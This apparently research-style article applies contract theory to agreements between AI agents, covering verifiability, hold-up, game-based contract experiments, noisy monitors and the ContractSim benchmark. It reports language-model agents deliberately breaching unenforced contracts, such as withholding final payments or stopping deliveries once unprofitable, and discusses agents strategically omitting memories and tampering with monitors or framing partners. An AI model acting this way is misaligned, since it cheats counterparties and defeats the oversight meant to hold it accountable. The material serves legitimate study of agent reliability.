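# Observing and verifying compliance in contracts between AI agents

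## What it means to observe, verify and enforce an agreement

AI agents are programs, most of them now built on large language models, that carry out tasks for a person or company with little supervision. Some tasks involve dealing with other agents, such as buying data, outsourcing work, or agreeing on a price and delivery date. An agent that makes such a deal needs a way to find out whether the other side kept it and, if not, a way to show this to whoever decides on the consequences. Economists have studied both problems among people and firms for decades in contract theory, and Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for their contributions to it.

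A contract is an agreement that sets out what each party must do and what it gets in return, often depending on events. Between AI agents, it can be a paragraph of English, a program, or something in between. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes it as an external representation of the agreement that all the agents can observe and sign off on. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, treat it more strictly, as a constraint that a whole course of events either satisfies or violates. A breach is a failure to do what the contract requires without an excuse. An excuse is an event outside the party's control that the contract accepts as a reason for not performing. The adjudicator, who may be a person, a court, a program or another AI model, rules on whether a breach occurred.

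Two agents can read their whole contract and still be unable to tell whether it was kept. Economists call a fact observable if the parties know it, whether or not they can prove it to anyone else, and verifiable if a party can prove it to the adjudicator. Rubinstein and Wolinsky, in a paper on renegotiation-proof contracts, credit the distinction to Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the Nobel prize, adds that an action may be hard to describe when the parties write the contract, even if everyone can see it afterwards.

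### A contract to clean data

As a running example, suppose a buyer agent hires a supplier agent to clean a batch of data by removing duplicate records, repairing broken dates and filling in missing addresses. The supplier can work carefully or carelessly, and careful work costs it 10 more (in computing time, say; the unit doesn't matter). The buyer runs an acceptance test on the finished batch. A careful batch passes 90% of the time and a careless one 50%, so care adds 40 percentage points to the chance of a pass. If a pass is all the buyer wants, care is worth its cost when a passing batch is worth at least 25 more to the buyer than a failing one, since 0.4 × 25 = 10.

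Both agents see the test result, and either can prove it to an adjudicator who has the test program and the batch file, because the adjudicator can run the test on the batch.

Other facts are clear to both agents, but an adjudicator can't verify them. Suppose the two agents have worked on the buyer's customer records for months. The supplier fills a gap in an address with a guess, and both agents know from their experience with these customers that the guess is lazy. An adjudicator new to the file sees a plausible address. The parties can ban lazy guesses in the contract, but the ban would be hard to enforce.

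Then there is the work itself. Only the supplier knows whether it went through the records properly or ran a quick script and hoped for the best. Economists call a choice of this kind a hidden action, and the incentive problem it causes moral hazard: the supplier bears the cost of care, while much of the benefit goes to a buyer who cannot see it. The test result is a clue to what the supplier did, and a fairly weak one. One careful batch in ten fails, and half the careless ones get through. (The buyer can have secrets too. It may have known that the raw file was corrupt when it sent it.)

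To enforce a contract, the adjudicator has to find that a breach occurred, and the party at fault then has to pay. Payment can fail in many ways, particularly when the party is software that owns nothing, but we assume from here on that a party pays whatever penalty the adjudicator orders. Even then, a larger penalty doesn't deter a breach that nobody can prove. If the data-cleaning contract sets a fine of 1,000 for careless work, but nobody can show the adjudicator that the work was careless, the supplier expects to pay nothing and still saves 10 by working carelessly.

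### Why contracts have gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) describes the ideal as a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall short of this ideal because they are incomplete, meaning that they leave some situations or duties unspecified, or specify them in terms that nobody can verify.

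Economists have never fully agreed on that last definition. Tirole (1999) complained in the survey *Incomplete Contracts* that the literature had no clear one and that people simply recognised an incomplete contract when they saw it. Tirole's standard is the best outcome the parties could reach given what each knows and what a court can verify. By that standard, a contract that pays on the acceptance test alone could count as complete if no other contract does better, even though it has no term about care. The looser definition is more useful here because the missing duty of care is what causes the trouble.

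Tirole lists three reasons that economists usually give for the gaps. First, the parties may not foresee everything. For example, the buyer's data source might switch to a new date format halfway through the job. Second, they may foresee everything but find it too much work to write down, since a full list of the ways a date can be broken is very long. Third, the contract may be hard to enforce, because a court must understand the terms and verify the events and actions they refer to.

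Of these, the cost of writing is the one AI agents seem most likely to reduce. A language model can draft a forty-page contract at very little cost, and Sajja and Zimmermann expect agents to make forming agreements much cheaper. But cheaper drafting doesn't help anyone prove that an answer was a lazy guess.

Tirole argues that lack of foresight, which looks like a stronger excuse for incompleteness, matters less on its own than economists had assumed. In this literature's models, rational parties invest based on what they expect to earn, so they must at least foresee their possible payoffs, even if they can't describe the circumstances that will produce them. For example, a research unit and its client may be unable to describe an invention in advance, but both know that there will be some number of candidate techniques and that at most one will be worth anything. They can number the candidates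 and sign a contract under which the research unit later names a technique, and the client either buys it at a preset price or rejects it and pays nothing. If the two can also commit never to renegotiate, this contract does as well as one that describes the invention in full. Tirole and Eric Maskin proved a general version of this result, under conditions on the parties' attitudes to risk and on what events reveal about their effort.

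If that is right, contracts are limited mostly by what a court can establish and whether the parties can keep themselves from renegotiating later. Tirole is also wary of the phrase "observable but not verifiable", because economists who use it tend to assume, without argument, that no procedure could get the parties to reveal to a court what they both know. Such procedures exist in theory, and they can work when the fact still affects what the parties want from future decisions, but they fail when it no longer matters to anyone's choices. Tirole's example is an employee's unmeasured past services to a firm. A lazy guess in a batch that the buyer has already used and thrown away is a similar case.

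### Hold-up

Unprovable facts do harm even before anyone breaks a promise. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), the published version of Hart's Nobel lecture, explains this with the example of owners who are considering building a power plant next to a coal mine. The contract fixes the quantity, quality and price of coal, but the parties cannot list every impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract permits it. The mine's owners can now demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because the plant has no alternative supplier. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The plant's owners foresee it, so they may instead build at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport for as long as the plant runs.

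The same thing can happen in the data-cleaning trade. Suppose the supplier could build a tool for this buyer's records. It would cost 60 to build and be worth 100 to the buyer and nothing to anyone else, so building it would create a gain of 40. Once the tool exists, both agents can see whether it is any good, but the adjudicator can confirm only that a program arrived, not that it is useful to this buyer.

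With no price settled in advance, the two bargain after the tool is finished. By then the supplier has already spent the 60, and only the 100 is left to divide. If they split it equally, as in the standard models, the supplier gets 50 for a tool that cost 60, so a supplier that foresees this doesn't build it.

The obvious repairs fail one after another:

- *A fixed price of 80 for any tool delivered.* The supplier hands over a worthless program that cost it nothing and collects the 80.
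- *A price of 80 that the buyer may accept or decline.* The buyer declines a perfectly good tool and pretends it is useless. Both still stand to gain from a trade, so they strike a new bargain, at 50.
- *A contribution of 30 towards the building costs, paid in advance.* A supplier that builds ends up with 30 + 50 − 60 = 20. A supplier that pockets the money and builds nothing ends up with 30.

Tirole's researcher and client could use the accept-or-decline contract so long as they never renegotiated. Tirole shows that once renegotiation is possible, no contract can secure the researcher more than half of the invention's value. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, had reached a similar conclusion about contracts with a built-in procedure for revising the price. What the procedure can do is severely limited because the parties can always tear up the original contract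 and write a new one.

In Tirole's model, a researcher chooses an effort *e*, which is also the probability of success, at a cost *g(e)* that rises at an increasing rate. If the invention is worth *V*, the efficient effort is where one more unit of effort costs as much as it brings in, *g′(e) = V*. A researcher who expects to keep half of that value stops at *g′(e) = V/2*, and so does some work, but less than is efficient.

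An alternative customer helps the supplier, but keeping one available can reduce the total gain. The Academy's paper uses the rule that a seller gets what the next-best buyer would pay plus half of the remaining gain. If some other buyer would pay 30 for the special tool, the supplier can expect 30 + (100 − 30)/2 = 65, and it builds the tool. If no such buyer exists, the supplier may prefer to make a general-purpose tool, which also costs 60 to make and is worth 80 to this buyer and 70 to others. Like putting the power plant halfway between the mines, this choice keeps other trading partners available but reduces the total gain. The general-purpose tool sells for 75 and earns the supplier 15, but the total gain is 20 instead of the 40 from the special tool.

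These numbers depend heavily on the equal split. A supplier that could count on 70 of the 100 would build the special tool. Hart considers contracts that give one side all the bargaining power, which protects that side's investment. The other side then has no reason to invest, since its partner will take the whole gain. So the remedy works when only one party has something to contribute that it cannot prove.

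The problem also arises only because the parties cannot contract on the investment. If an adjudicator could verify that the supplier had built a good tool, the parties would agree on a payment of 80 for a good tool and nothing for a bad one, and each would come out 20 ahead. Grossman and Hart's model centers on investments that cannot be verified in this way. Its two managers observe each other's investments and have no secrets from each other, but neither can prove to a court how much effort the other put into, say, setting up a well-run firm. Grossman and Hart's remedy was to choose who owns the assets, because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

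### When both parties are AI agents

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied this theory to AI to explain why AI systems so often do what their designers asked for rather than what they wanted. They compared a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training, to an incomplete contract. Designers leave things out much as people who draft contracts do, because they can't think of everything and spelling out what they do think of takes effort. A robot that earns reward for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase that appears in its path, because the formula doesn't mention vases, while a human worker whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around it. They argue that the worker's contract contains implied terms, supplied by law and custom and backed by the prospect of being fired or feeling ashamed. They conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI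 will need similar support from outside the reward function.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were writing about a human who designs or employs an AI agent. Here both parties are AI agents, so the analogy needs adjusting. A designer who discovers a bad reward function can rewrite it, whereas a buyer agent has no access to the supplier's objectives and can only offer money or threaten penalties. Contract theory also applies more literally here. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's AI counterpart of a fact that no court can verify is an unsolved learning problem, which is a rather loose match. Between a buyer agent and a supplier agent, there is an actual fact that cannot be proved to an actual adjudicator. Their point about implied terms carries over too. A supplier agent that deletes every customer with an unusual name has removed a lot of messy records, and whether it broke the contract depends on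 terms that nobody wrote down.

AI agents also differ from the firms in Hart's examples, and some of the differences make proof easier. The operator of an agent can keep a full trace, meaning the recorded sequence of its inputs, messages, tool calls and outputs, which has no equivalent in a coal mine. With a trace, an adjudicator might be able to tell whether the supplier checked every record or ran a quick script. But the supplier's side usually holds the trace, and even a complete trace does not settle whether the work was careful. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) also raises the possibility that agents will manage their own memories strategically, for instance by choosing not to record something. An agent that expects a dispute has a motive to do that.

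Hadfield and Koh also point out that AI agents may be able to read each other's source code and act on what they find, which could let them commit in ways that people can't. In the hold-up example, the buyer got its discount by declining the tool and then reopening the bargain. If the supplier could see from the buyer's code that it never reopens a bargain, a price of 80 would hold. It is doubtful that current agents can offer such assurance because, as Hadfield and Koh stress, the goals and behaviour of systems built on language models are opaque even to the people who train them.

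Other differences make things harder. An operator can copy, alter or replace an agent overnight, so the agent that answers for a failed batch may not be the one that cleaned it. A penalty therefore has to fall on whoever is responsible for both agents. Agents can also make and carry out agreements faster than people can review them. A human adjudicator could review only a few of thousands of disputes, so a program or model would have to decide the rest.

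There is also no established court that hears AI agents as parties. Hadfield and Koh leave open what legal infrastructure such agents will need. Firms can assume a good deal about their judges, though Tirole warns that even judges may skimp on the details of a case, lack the background to follow it, or collude with one of the parties. Two AI agents have to agree on who will judge them before they can know which facts are verifiable. A program that reruns the acceptance test can confirm only a pass or a fail. A language model might recognise a lazy guess at an address if it has read the buyer's customer records, but probably not otherwise.

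## What contract experiments let the contract see

Computer scientists have tested contracts between AI agents mostly in simulated games. The program that runs the game holds every position and every move, so a payment can depend on any of them without anyone having to prove what happened. If the data-cleaning job were such a game, the supplier's quick script would be in the program's memory, and a contract could charge the supplier for using it. Contracts do well under these conditions, but it is much less clear how well they would do if somebody had to find out what the agents did.

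### Contracts as automatic transfers

Much of this work builds on *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), which studied reinforcement-learning agents. These agents learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Because each agent pursues only its own reward, they do badly in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all of them end up worse off if everyone does. Christoffersen and colleagues let the agents sign contracts without making them any less selfish.

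The setting is a Markov game. At each step the game is in some state *s*, every agent picks an action, and the state and actions together determine each agent's reward and the probability of each next state. A contract is a rule that sets a transfer *θᵢ(s, a)* for each agent *i*, based on the state and all the agents' actions, *a*. The agent then receives *rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a)*, its ordinary reward plus the transfer. The transfers always add up to zero, so a contract only moves reward between agents. Before play starts, one agent proposes a contract. If any other agent vetoes it, they all play the original game.

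An agent cannot break such a contract. It can still act selfishly, but the game then immediately deducts the agreed transfer, so no adjudicator is needed. Automatic enforcement also removes a real problem from the experiment, since language-model agents tend to violate unenforced contracts when it benefits them, according to *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if every agent can observe the full state, and the choice of contracts is rich enough, then every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents the highest total reward they could achieve together. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. It is subgame-perfect if this holds from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches.

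A two-agent example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose each agent earns 1 if both act selfishly and 2 if both cooperate. The proposer offers a contract with a large penalty for failing to cooperate, plus a fixed transfer that leaves the other agent with 1, which is what it would get by vetoing. The other agent has no reason to refuse. They cooperate, the total is 4, and the proposer keeps 3. Since the proposer keeps everything above what the other agent would get by vetoing, it wants the total to be as large as possible. If an equilibrium fell short of the maximum total, the proposer could offer a better contract and keep the difference.

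The theorem is only about the total, and in this example one agent takes the entire gain. The argument also depends on the heavy payment, which works because it falls only on an agent that failed to cooperate, so applying it requires information about what each agent did.

### When the next state shows who deviated

Reading every action is a lot to ask, and Christoffersen and colleagues give a condition under which the resulting state is enough. They call it detectable deviations. Take a plan that the agents have agreed to follow, and list the states that could come next if agent 1 alone departs from it. Do the same for agent 2, and so on. If *D₁* and *D₂* are two of these lists, the condition requires that they have no state in common, and likewise for every other pair of agents. When a state from agent 2's list turns up, agent 2 must be the one that deviated. (For the contract to be safe,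 the lists must also leave out any state that could arise when everyone follows the plan. Otherwise the payment could fall on an agent that did nothing wrong.)

Suppose two suppliers clean the same file, one repairing the dates and the other the addresses. If a careless supplier always leaves an error in its own column and a careful one never does, the finished file shows who was careless, so nobody has to watch either of them work.

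Ambiguous addresses add noise, because a careful supplier occasionally gets one wrong and a careless supplier sometimes gets lucky. Either supplier could then deliver a file with one bad address or a file with none, so the lists overlap and the condition fails. The acceptance test from the data-cleaning contract fails the condition completely, since careful and careless work can each lead to a pass or a fail.

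A contract can set an arbitrarily high payment for violations if compliant and noncompliant behavior never produce the same observations, because a compliant agent will never have to make the payment. If the observations overlap, compliant agents sometimes have to pay, so a higher payment also costs them more.

The condition is all-or-nothing, which limits its use as a guide to real systems. A one-in-a-million glitch that could turn any state into any other would violate it just as a very poor test does, though the agents would hardly notice the glitch. So the condition identifies when the state is proof, but it doesn't measure how much the agents lose when the state is only evidence.

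The expanded journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), still requires full observability for its optimality theorem. It adds a weaker result, that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare under partial observability. This helps in deciding which contracts to allow, but it doesn't show how far the best available contract falls short of the optimum. Partial observability usually means that the agents see only part of the state. Faulty inputs to a payment rule are a separate problem, and either problem can occur without the other.

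In a separate line of research, the party that pays does not see the action. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), payments depend on observable outcomes. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) remarks that designing the contract would be much easier if the payment could depend on the action itself.

### What the game contracts measure

Christoffersen and colleagues tested their contracts in five games, ranging from single-move ones such as the Prisoner's Dilemma to simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. They used groups of two, four and eight agents.

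Two of the games show how much information a simple contract can need. In Harvest, agents pick apples, which grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, so a greedy group ends up with no apples. The contract makes an agent pay the others when it picks an apple from a sparse patch. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river, and clearing waste earns nothing by itself. The contract makes the other agents pay an agent for each piece of waste it clears.

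Each contract takes one sentence to write, and the agents only have to agree on the size of the payment. But applying the Harvest contract requires knowing who picked each apple and how many other apples were growing around it at that moment, and applying the Cleanup contract requires knowing who removed each piece of waste. The simulator already has this information because it needs it to run the game.

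A fishery might be the closest real-world equivalent of Harvest. Somebody would have to record each boat's catch and survey the fish stock at the place and time of the catch, and crews have reasons to misreport both. Paying for waste removal raises a different concern, because an agent might dump waste and then collect the payment for clearing it. All of this gets harder with more agents. If an apple is missing, only one other agent could have taken it in a group of two, compared with seven in a group of eight.

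Haupt and colleagues developed a training method for a different practical difficulty, which is learning to judge a proposed contract. An agent has to know how everyone will behave under the contract, and it can learn that only by trying many contracts, most of them bad. The method is worthwhile, but it does not help determine who took the apple.

### Contracts between language models

Later experiments replaced the trained agents with language models and kept observation perfect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting models to cooperate. It tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was instructed to maximise its own points.

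The models played four social dilemmas. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 2. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers are tempted to undercut each other until the price reaches the minimum. In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to put in more money, and a business partner decides whether to share the returns. In the fourth game, three players each choose whether to contribute to a common pool.

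In the contract condition, each model first drafted a contract that attached transfers to actions. The models voted on the drafts, and the winning draft took effect if all the models accepted it. They then played the game once, and the environment read their actions and paid the transfers.

Tewolde and colleagues scaled the results so that 0 is what the players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The table gives each arrangement's average score on this scale and the information the arrangement relies on.

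| Arrangement | Information it relies on | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with transfers | Every player's action | 0.80 |
| Mediation, where a third party plays for those who delegate to it | Who delegated | 0.70 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | The partner's past actions | 0.59 |
| Reputation, with a new partner each round | The new partner's past interactions | 0.32 |
| Reputation with longer chains of history | The same, plus those of its earlier partners, and so on | 0.23 |
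| None | Nothing | 0.07 |

Contracts come out ahead, with a very large gap between 0.07 and 0.80. Most of the models could also draft a contract that worked in the simpler games in at least three-quarters of their tries. In the three-player contribution game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. The Trust Game was harder, with a share of 83% for Claude and between 50% and 67% for the other models.

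Scores under contracts varied widely by model. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 and GPT-4o scored 0.45. (Scores can exceed 1 because transfers can give one player more than its share from mutual cooperation.) When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switch to better-performing models, contracts, mediation and repeated play all recovered at least 99% of the gain. So contracts have an advantage mainly in mixed populations that include weaker models.

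All these scores assume perfect information about past actions. The theory in CoopEval assumes that players observe exactly what everyone did at earlier decision points, and the environment pays transfers based on the same information. In the Trust Game, the business partner chooses without seeing the investor's choice, but a contract can still charge the investor for holding back because the environment has access to that choice.

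That assumption probably favours contracts over repeated play. An agent can stop cooperating once it knows its partner cheated, so repeated play only needs actions to be observable. Contracts need them to be verifiable, because outside a game an agent has to convince an adjudicator before it can collect a transfer. If both parties could recognise a lazy guess but nobody else could, the 0.59 for repetition would stay roughly the same, but the contract could not penalise the guess. Mediation might be affected even less than repetition, because the mediator makes the move itself and doesn't need to check afterwards what the player did, though this requires the player to give up control.

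*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tests a fallible judge that decides whether an action earns its payment. Two players cross a board of coloured tiles, giving up a chip of the right colour for each step, and they can agree to cover some of each other's steps. In one version, a program carries out the agreement. In another, a language model acts as the judge, rereading the whole negotiation at every move to decide whether the agreement covers it. Three of the judge's 1,155 approvals were wrong, each because it confused a tile with a nearby one.

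That accuracy is impressive, but the judge had exact information about which player wanted to enter which tile and only had to interpret the agreement. The figure also covers only approved moves, so it doesn't show how often the judge refused a move that the agreement covered.

The same researchers ran a smaller test in which they hid each player's position, goal and chips from the other during the negotiation. In games where one player could finish without help, the stronger player negotiated a net 5.1 points with this information hidden, down from 12.9. The game still used complete information to carry out the deal, so the test shows that information matters for bargaining but not what happens when the payment itself is based on bad information.

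### A noisy Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Christoffersen and colleagues use, an agent gains 1 by defecting, and the contract transfers 1.5 from a defector to the other agent. If the contract detects defection without error, a defector ends up 0.5 worse off, so both agents cooperate.

Suppose the game no longer reads the actions directly and relies on a monitor that sometimes misreports them. The monitor flags an agent that defected with probability *q*, the detection rate, and an agent that cooperated with probability *p*, the false alarm rate. A flagged agent pays a transfer *t* to the other agent. Assume the flags are independent, so that an agent's action affects only its own chance of being flagged.

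An agent that cooperates expects to pay *pt*. An agent that defects expects to pay *qt* but gains 1. What it receives from the other agent is the same either way, so it can leave that out of the comparison. Cooperation is at least as good as defection if

*(q − p) × t ≥ 1.*

With the original transfer of 1.5, the gap between the two rates must be at least 2/3. A monitor that catches 60% of defectors and wrongly flags 10% of cooperators has a gap of only 0.5. Defecting then raises an agent's expected payment by 0.75 but gains it 1, so both agents defect under a contract that worked perfectly in the original game. Raising the transfer to 2 is just enough to restore cooperation.

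Catching more defectors doesn't help if false alarms rise too. If a monitor flags 90% of defectors and 30% of cooperators, the gap between the two rates is 0.6, so the transfer of 1.5 still fails.

The acceptance test in the data-cleaning contract fits the same formula if a failed test counts as a flag. The detection rate is 0.5, the false alarm rate is 0.1, and the supplier saves 10 by being careless, so the transfer has to be at least 10/(0.5 − 0.1) = 25. The test can't prove whether the supplier was careful with any single batch, but it can still give the supplier a reason to be careful. It takes much less noise to violate the detectability condition than to make a contract useless.

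However, false alarms can penalize an agent that cooperated. With a transfer of 2 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, there is an 18% chance that the monitor flags exactly one of two agents that both cooperated (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). In CoopEval's version of the game, mutual cooperation pays each player 2, so the flagged agent would leave with nothing and the other with 4. Over many games this evens out if the two have the same false alarm rate. If one has a rate of 0.1 and the other 0.3, the second pays 0.4 more per game on average than the first, despite doing nothing wrong, and it may well veto the contract.

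Both agents now have a reason to interfere with the monitor. If an agent cuts its own detection rate from 0.6 to 0.3, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the required transfer rises from 2 to 5. Because the transfer goes to the other agent, each agent also gains by getting its partner flagged. A bigger transfer makes up for a worse monitor, but it also raises the reward for tampering.

The transfer must also be larger if an agent's defection sometimes gets its partner flagged, because the defector then collects a transfer. If defection raises the partner's chance of a flag by *r*, the requirement becomes *(q − p − r) × t ≥ 1*. With *r* = 0.2, the minimum transfer for the monitor above is 3.33.

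### How to judge a contract experiment

A reader can go through any of these experiments with five questions. Harvest is a good one to practise on.

1. What does the payment depend on? The contract's description in words can be misleading here, and it's better to list the actual inputs. For Harvest they are the identity of the picker, the time and place of each pick, and the number of apples nearby.
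2. Who measures those inputs? In Harvest the simulator does, and it has no stake in the result. In a trade between two companies' agents, the measurements might come from a log that one of the companies keeps.
3. What does the measurement cost, and how often is it wrong? The answer for Harvest is zero and never. If an experiment does report an error rate, it should give missed defections and false alarms separately, because the transfer has to grow as the gap between the two rates shrinks.
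4. Can the agents influence the measurement? They can't in Harvest, where the only way to avoid the charge is to leave the apple alone. A real agent might pick at night, bribe the surveyor, or blame a neighbour.
5. Which changes would test the result? The simplest is to add random errors to the inputs and see at what point cooperation collapses. A harder test would let agents pay to hide an action or to frame a partner. Experimenters should run each one with the old transfer and again after the agents have had a chance to renegotiate it, since a contract that fails at 1.5 may work at 2. They should also check for limits on the transfer. In one version of the tile game players can promise at most 20 points, so they could not raise the payment indefinitely to make up for a bad monitor.

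A monitoring fee would be easy to add to CoopEval, where contracts recovered 0.80 of the possible gain and repeated play recovered 0.59. If partners in repeated play could see each other's moves for free, a fee of more than 0.21 of the possible gain would make contracts do worse than repeated play, even if the monitor never made a mistake.

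## How language-model agents behave when nothing enforces the contract

In CoopEval and the other games so far, the simulator moved the money, so no agent had to decide whether to keep its word. Sajja and Zimmermann, working with Max Kleiman-Weiner and Tan Zhi-Xuan, left that decision to the agents in their test suite, ContractSim. Two language models negotiate a supply contract in English, and agents then carry out contracts of this kind over eleven simulated weeks. An agent that breaks the contract faces no penalty beyond the risk that the other side stops performing too.

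### A catering contract

In the main version of the game, a customer and a caterer spend up to 50 rounds negotiating a contract for pizza, pasta and soup. They can propose any terms, but the contract must state the price of each dish, the number of each dish due in every production week and the amount due in every payment week. If they fail to agree, neither gains anything.

The performance stage alternates between six payment weeks and five production weeks, starting and ending with a payment. In a production week, the caterer orders mozzarella, basil and tomatoes, cooks what it can and delivers it. In the two calmest of the six environments, nothing is random. In the two harshest, ingredient prices jump between a low and a high value, an order for six units may bring anything from three to six although the caterer pays for all six, and up to two units of each leftover ingredient spoil before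 the next round. Once performance starts, the agents can't talk, renegotiate or issue refunds.

In one of the test contracts, each side reaches a point where it would gain by breaking the contract. The contract requires two of each dish in every production week, for $180 in total, and the customer pays in installments of $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6. After the third payment, the caterer has received $142 and made only two of its five deliveries. The remaining payments total $38, but at average prices the ingredients for the other three deliveries cost $72, even if every order arrives in full. A caterer that cares only about profit should therefore stop cooking. The customer can gain by not paying the last $6, due in week 11, because the caterer has no deliveries left to withhold by then.

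### Who sees what

Both agents see every payment and every delivery. Only the caterer sees the ingredient prices, the quantities that reach its kitchen, the spoilage and its remaining stock. The customer doesn't even know the odds of a bad week. (It has private information of its own, namely its budget and how much each dish is worth to it.)

If two soups are due and one arrives, both agents can observe the shortfall, but the customer can't tell whether the tomatoes rotted, prices rose or the caterer never ordered enough. The caterer's ordering is a hidden action, like the data-cleaning supplier's level of care. Non-payment is easier to interpret, because the customer has its money from the start and nothing in the environment can stop it from paying.

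### From English to a pass-or-fail test

To score an agreement, Sajja and Zimmermann had a language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, translate it into a list of dish prices, deliveries due, payments due and contingency clauses, which change the parties' duties when a stated event happens. The list defines a constraint *C(τ)* on the trajectory *τ*, the full record of the game. *C(τ)* equals 1 when both parties met every obligation and 0 otherwise.

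A contract's satisfiability is the probability that *C(τ)* = 1 when both parties do their best to comply. Sajja and Zimmermann set the threshold at 95%, which is demanding for a contract with five weekly deliveries. A caterer with a 99% chance of making each delivery just meets it (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95), but one with a 90% chance completes the whole contract only 59% of the time.

The translator recognises four contingency clauses. The caterer may replace one dish with another or carry a shortfall over to the next delivery. The customer may deduct the value of missing dishes from its next payment, and either side may end the contract after a violation. All four depend on deliveries and payments, which both agents see. The translator would leave out a clause that excused the caterer when its basil spoiled, because only the caterer sees the spoilage. No final agreement contained anything the translator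 could not handle, and a manual check found that it had translated all of them correctly. The prompts required exact numbers, which probably helped.

### Three reference players

ContractSim includes three computed players, which serve both as opponents for the models and as a standard of comparison:

- *The complier* does as well for itself as it can while keeping to the contract with at least 95% probability, or as reliably as possible if 95% is out of reach. As a customer, it pays on schedule whatever arrives.
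- *The exploiter* takes advantage of a complier. As a caterer it collects the payments and never cooks, and as a customer it never pays.
- *The conditional complier* behaves like the complier until the other side violates the contract, then stops performing for good.

The conditional complier makes no allowance for bad luck. If a careful caterer falls short and no clause covers the shortfall, the conditional customer pays nothing more. The complying caterer violated the terms in five of its 180 games (2.8%), and each time the conditional customer stopped paying.

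The true failure rate for an honest caterer may well be higher, because the main games all used the same random seed. Twenty of the 180 contracts had an uncertain environment and no clause to soften a shortfall. Their satisfiability averages about 70%, so they alone should produce about six failures.

### What the models agreed to

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated three times for each combination of pairing and environment, and reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. Of those agreements, 84.9% left both sides at least as well off as no deal, and the rest left at least one side worse off. Only 77.4% met the 95% bar. Average satisfiability was 90%, so even two honest parties would break about one contract in ten. In 14% to 32% of the deals, depending on the model, the caterer had already passed over a feasible offer better than the one it ended up with.

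Most of the problems occurred in the harshest environments. In the environment where the customer also placed a low value on the food, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple formula that starts with high demands and lowers them as the deadline approaches could find such contracts there without using the other side's private information.

None of the 159 agreements let the caterer substitute dishes or carry over a shortfall, or let the customer deduct for one. This is surprising, since the caterer knows half its basil may go missing. Such clauses could have given both sides more at the same level of reliability. When Sajja and Zimmermann told the models to consider contingency clauses, the models added them, but satisfiability hardly improved. Easy drafting evidently doesn't fill the gaps in a contract by itself, because the drafter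 also has to work out which clause would help.

### How the models performed

For the performance stage, Sajja and Zimmermann used 180 contracts they generated themselves, so that bad negotiating could not explain a breach. Each model played each contract in both roles against all three reference players. Including the games between reference players, there were 4,860 games.

The table covers the games against a conditional complier, a partner that performs as long as the model does. A breach counts as unprovoked if the other side had not broken the contract first. The last three columns divide the breaches by apparent cause.

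| Role and model | Games with an unprovoked breach | Deliberate | Planning failure | Misread terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 89.6% | 0% | 10.4% |
| Customer, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 96.3% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Customer, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 94.9% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Caterer, Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 89.3% | 9.3% | 1.3% |
| Caterer, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 27.6% | 65.5% | 6.9% |
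| Caterer, GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 50.0% | 31.8% | 18.2% |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically waited for the last delivery, then withheld the final payment. It complied in 83% of payment weeks, or five out of six. Its average utility (unspent budget plus the value of the food) was 366, compared with 344 for the conditional complier in the same role. In one game that Sajja and Zimmermann describe, Claude Opus 5 as caterer delivered on schedule until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, then deliberately stopped.

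The causes of the breaches are less certain than the breaches themselves. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned causes in a single pass, using each agent's written reasoning and its record of orders, deliveries and payments, but 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches as a customer came with no usable reasoning. Still, it is hard to see how a customer with money could fail to pay by accident, other than by misreading the contract. The distinction between accidental and deliberate breaches matters more for caterers. Gemini's breaches were mostly failures to have enough ingredients or cash, but its customer would have seen the same missing soup as Claude's customer did.

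Making contracts easier to fulfil, by raising satisfiability from 55% to 95%, left the breach rate about the same. Adding contingency clauses made no difference either. This is consistent with agents choosing to breach because they benefited from it. But the averages pool the three models, so they could mask a fall in Gemini's accidental breaches.

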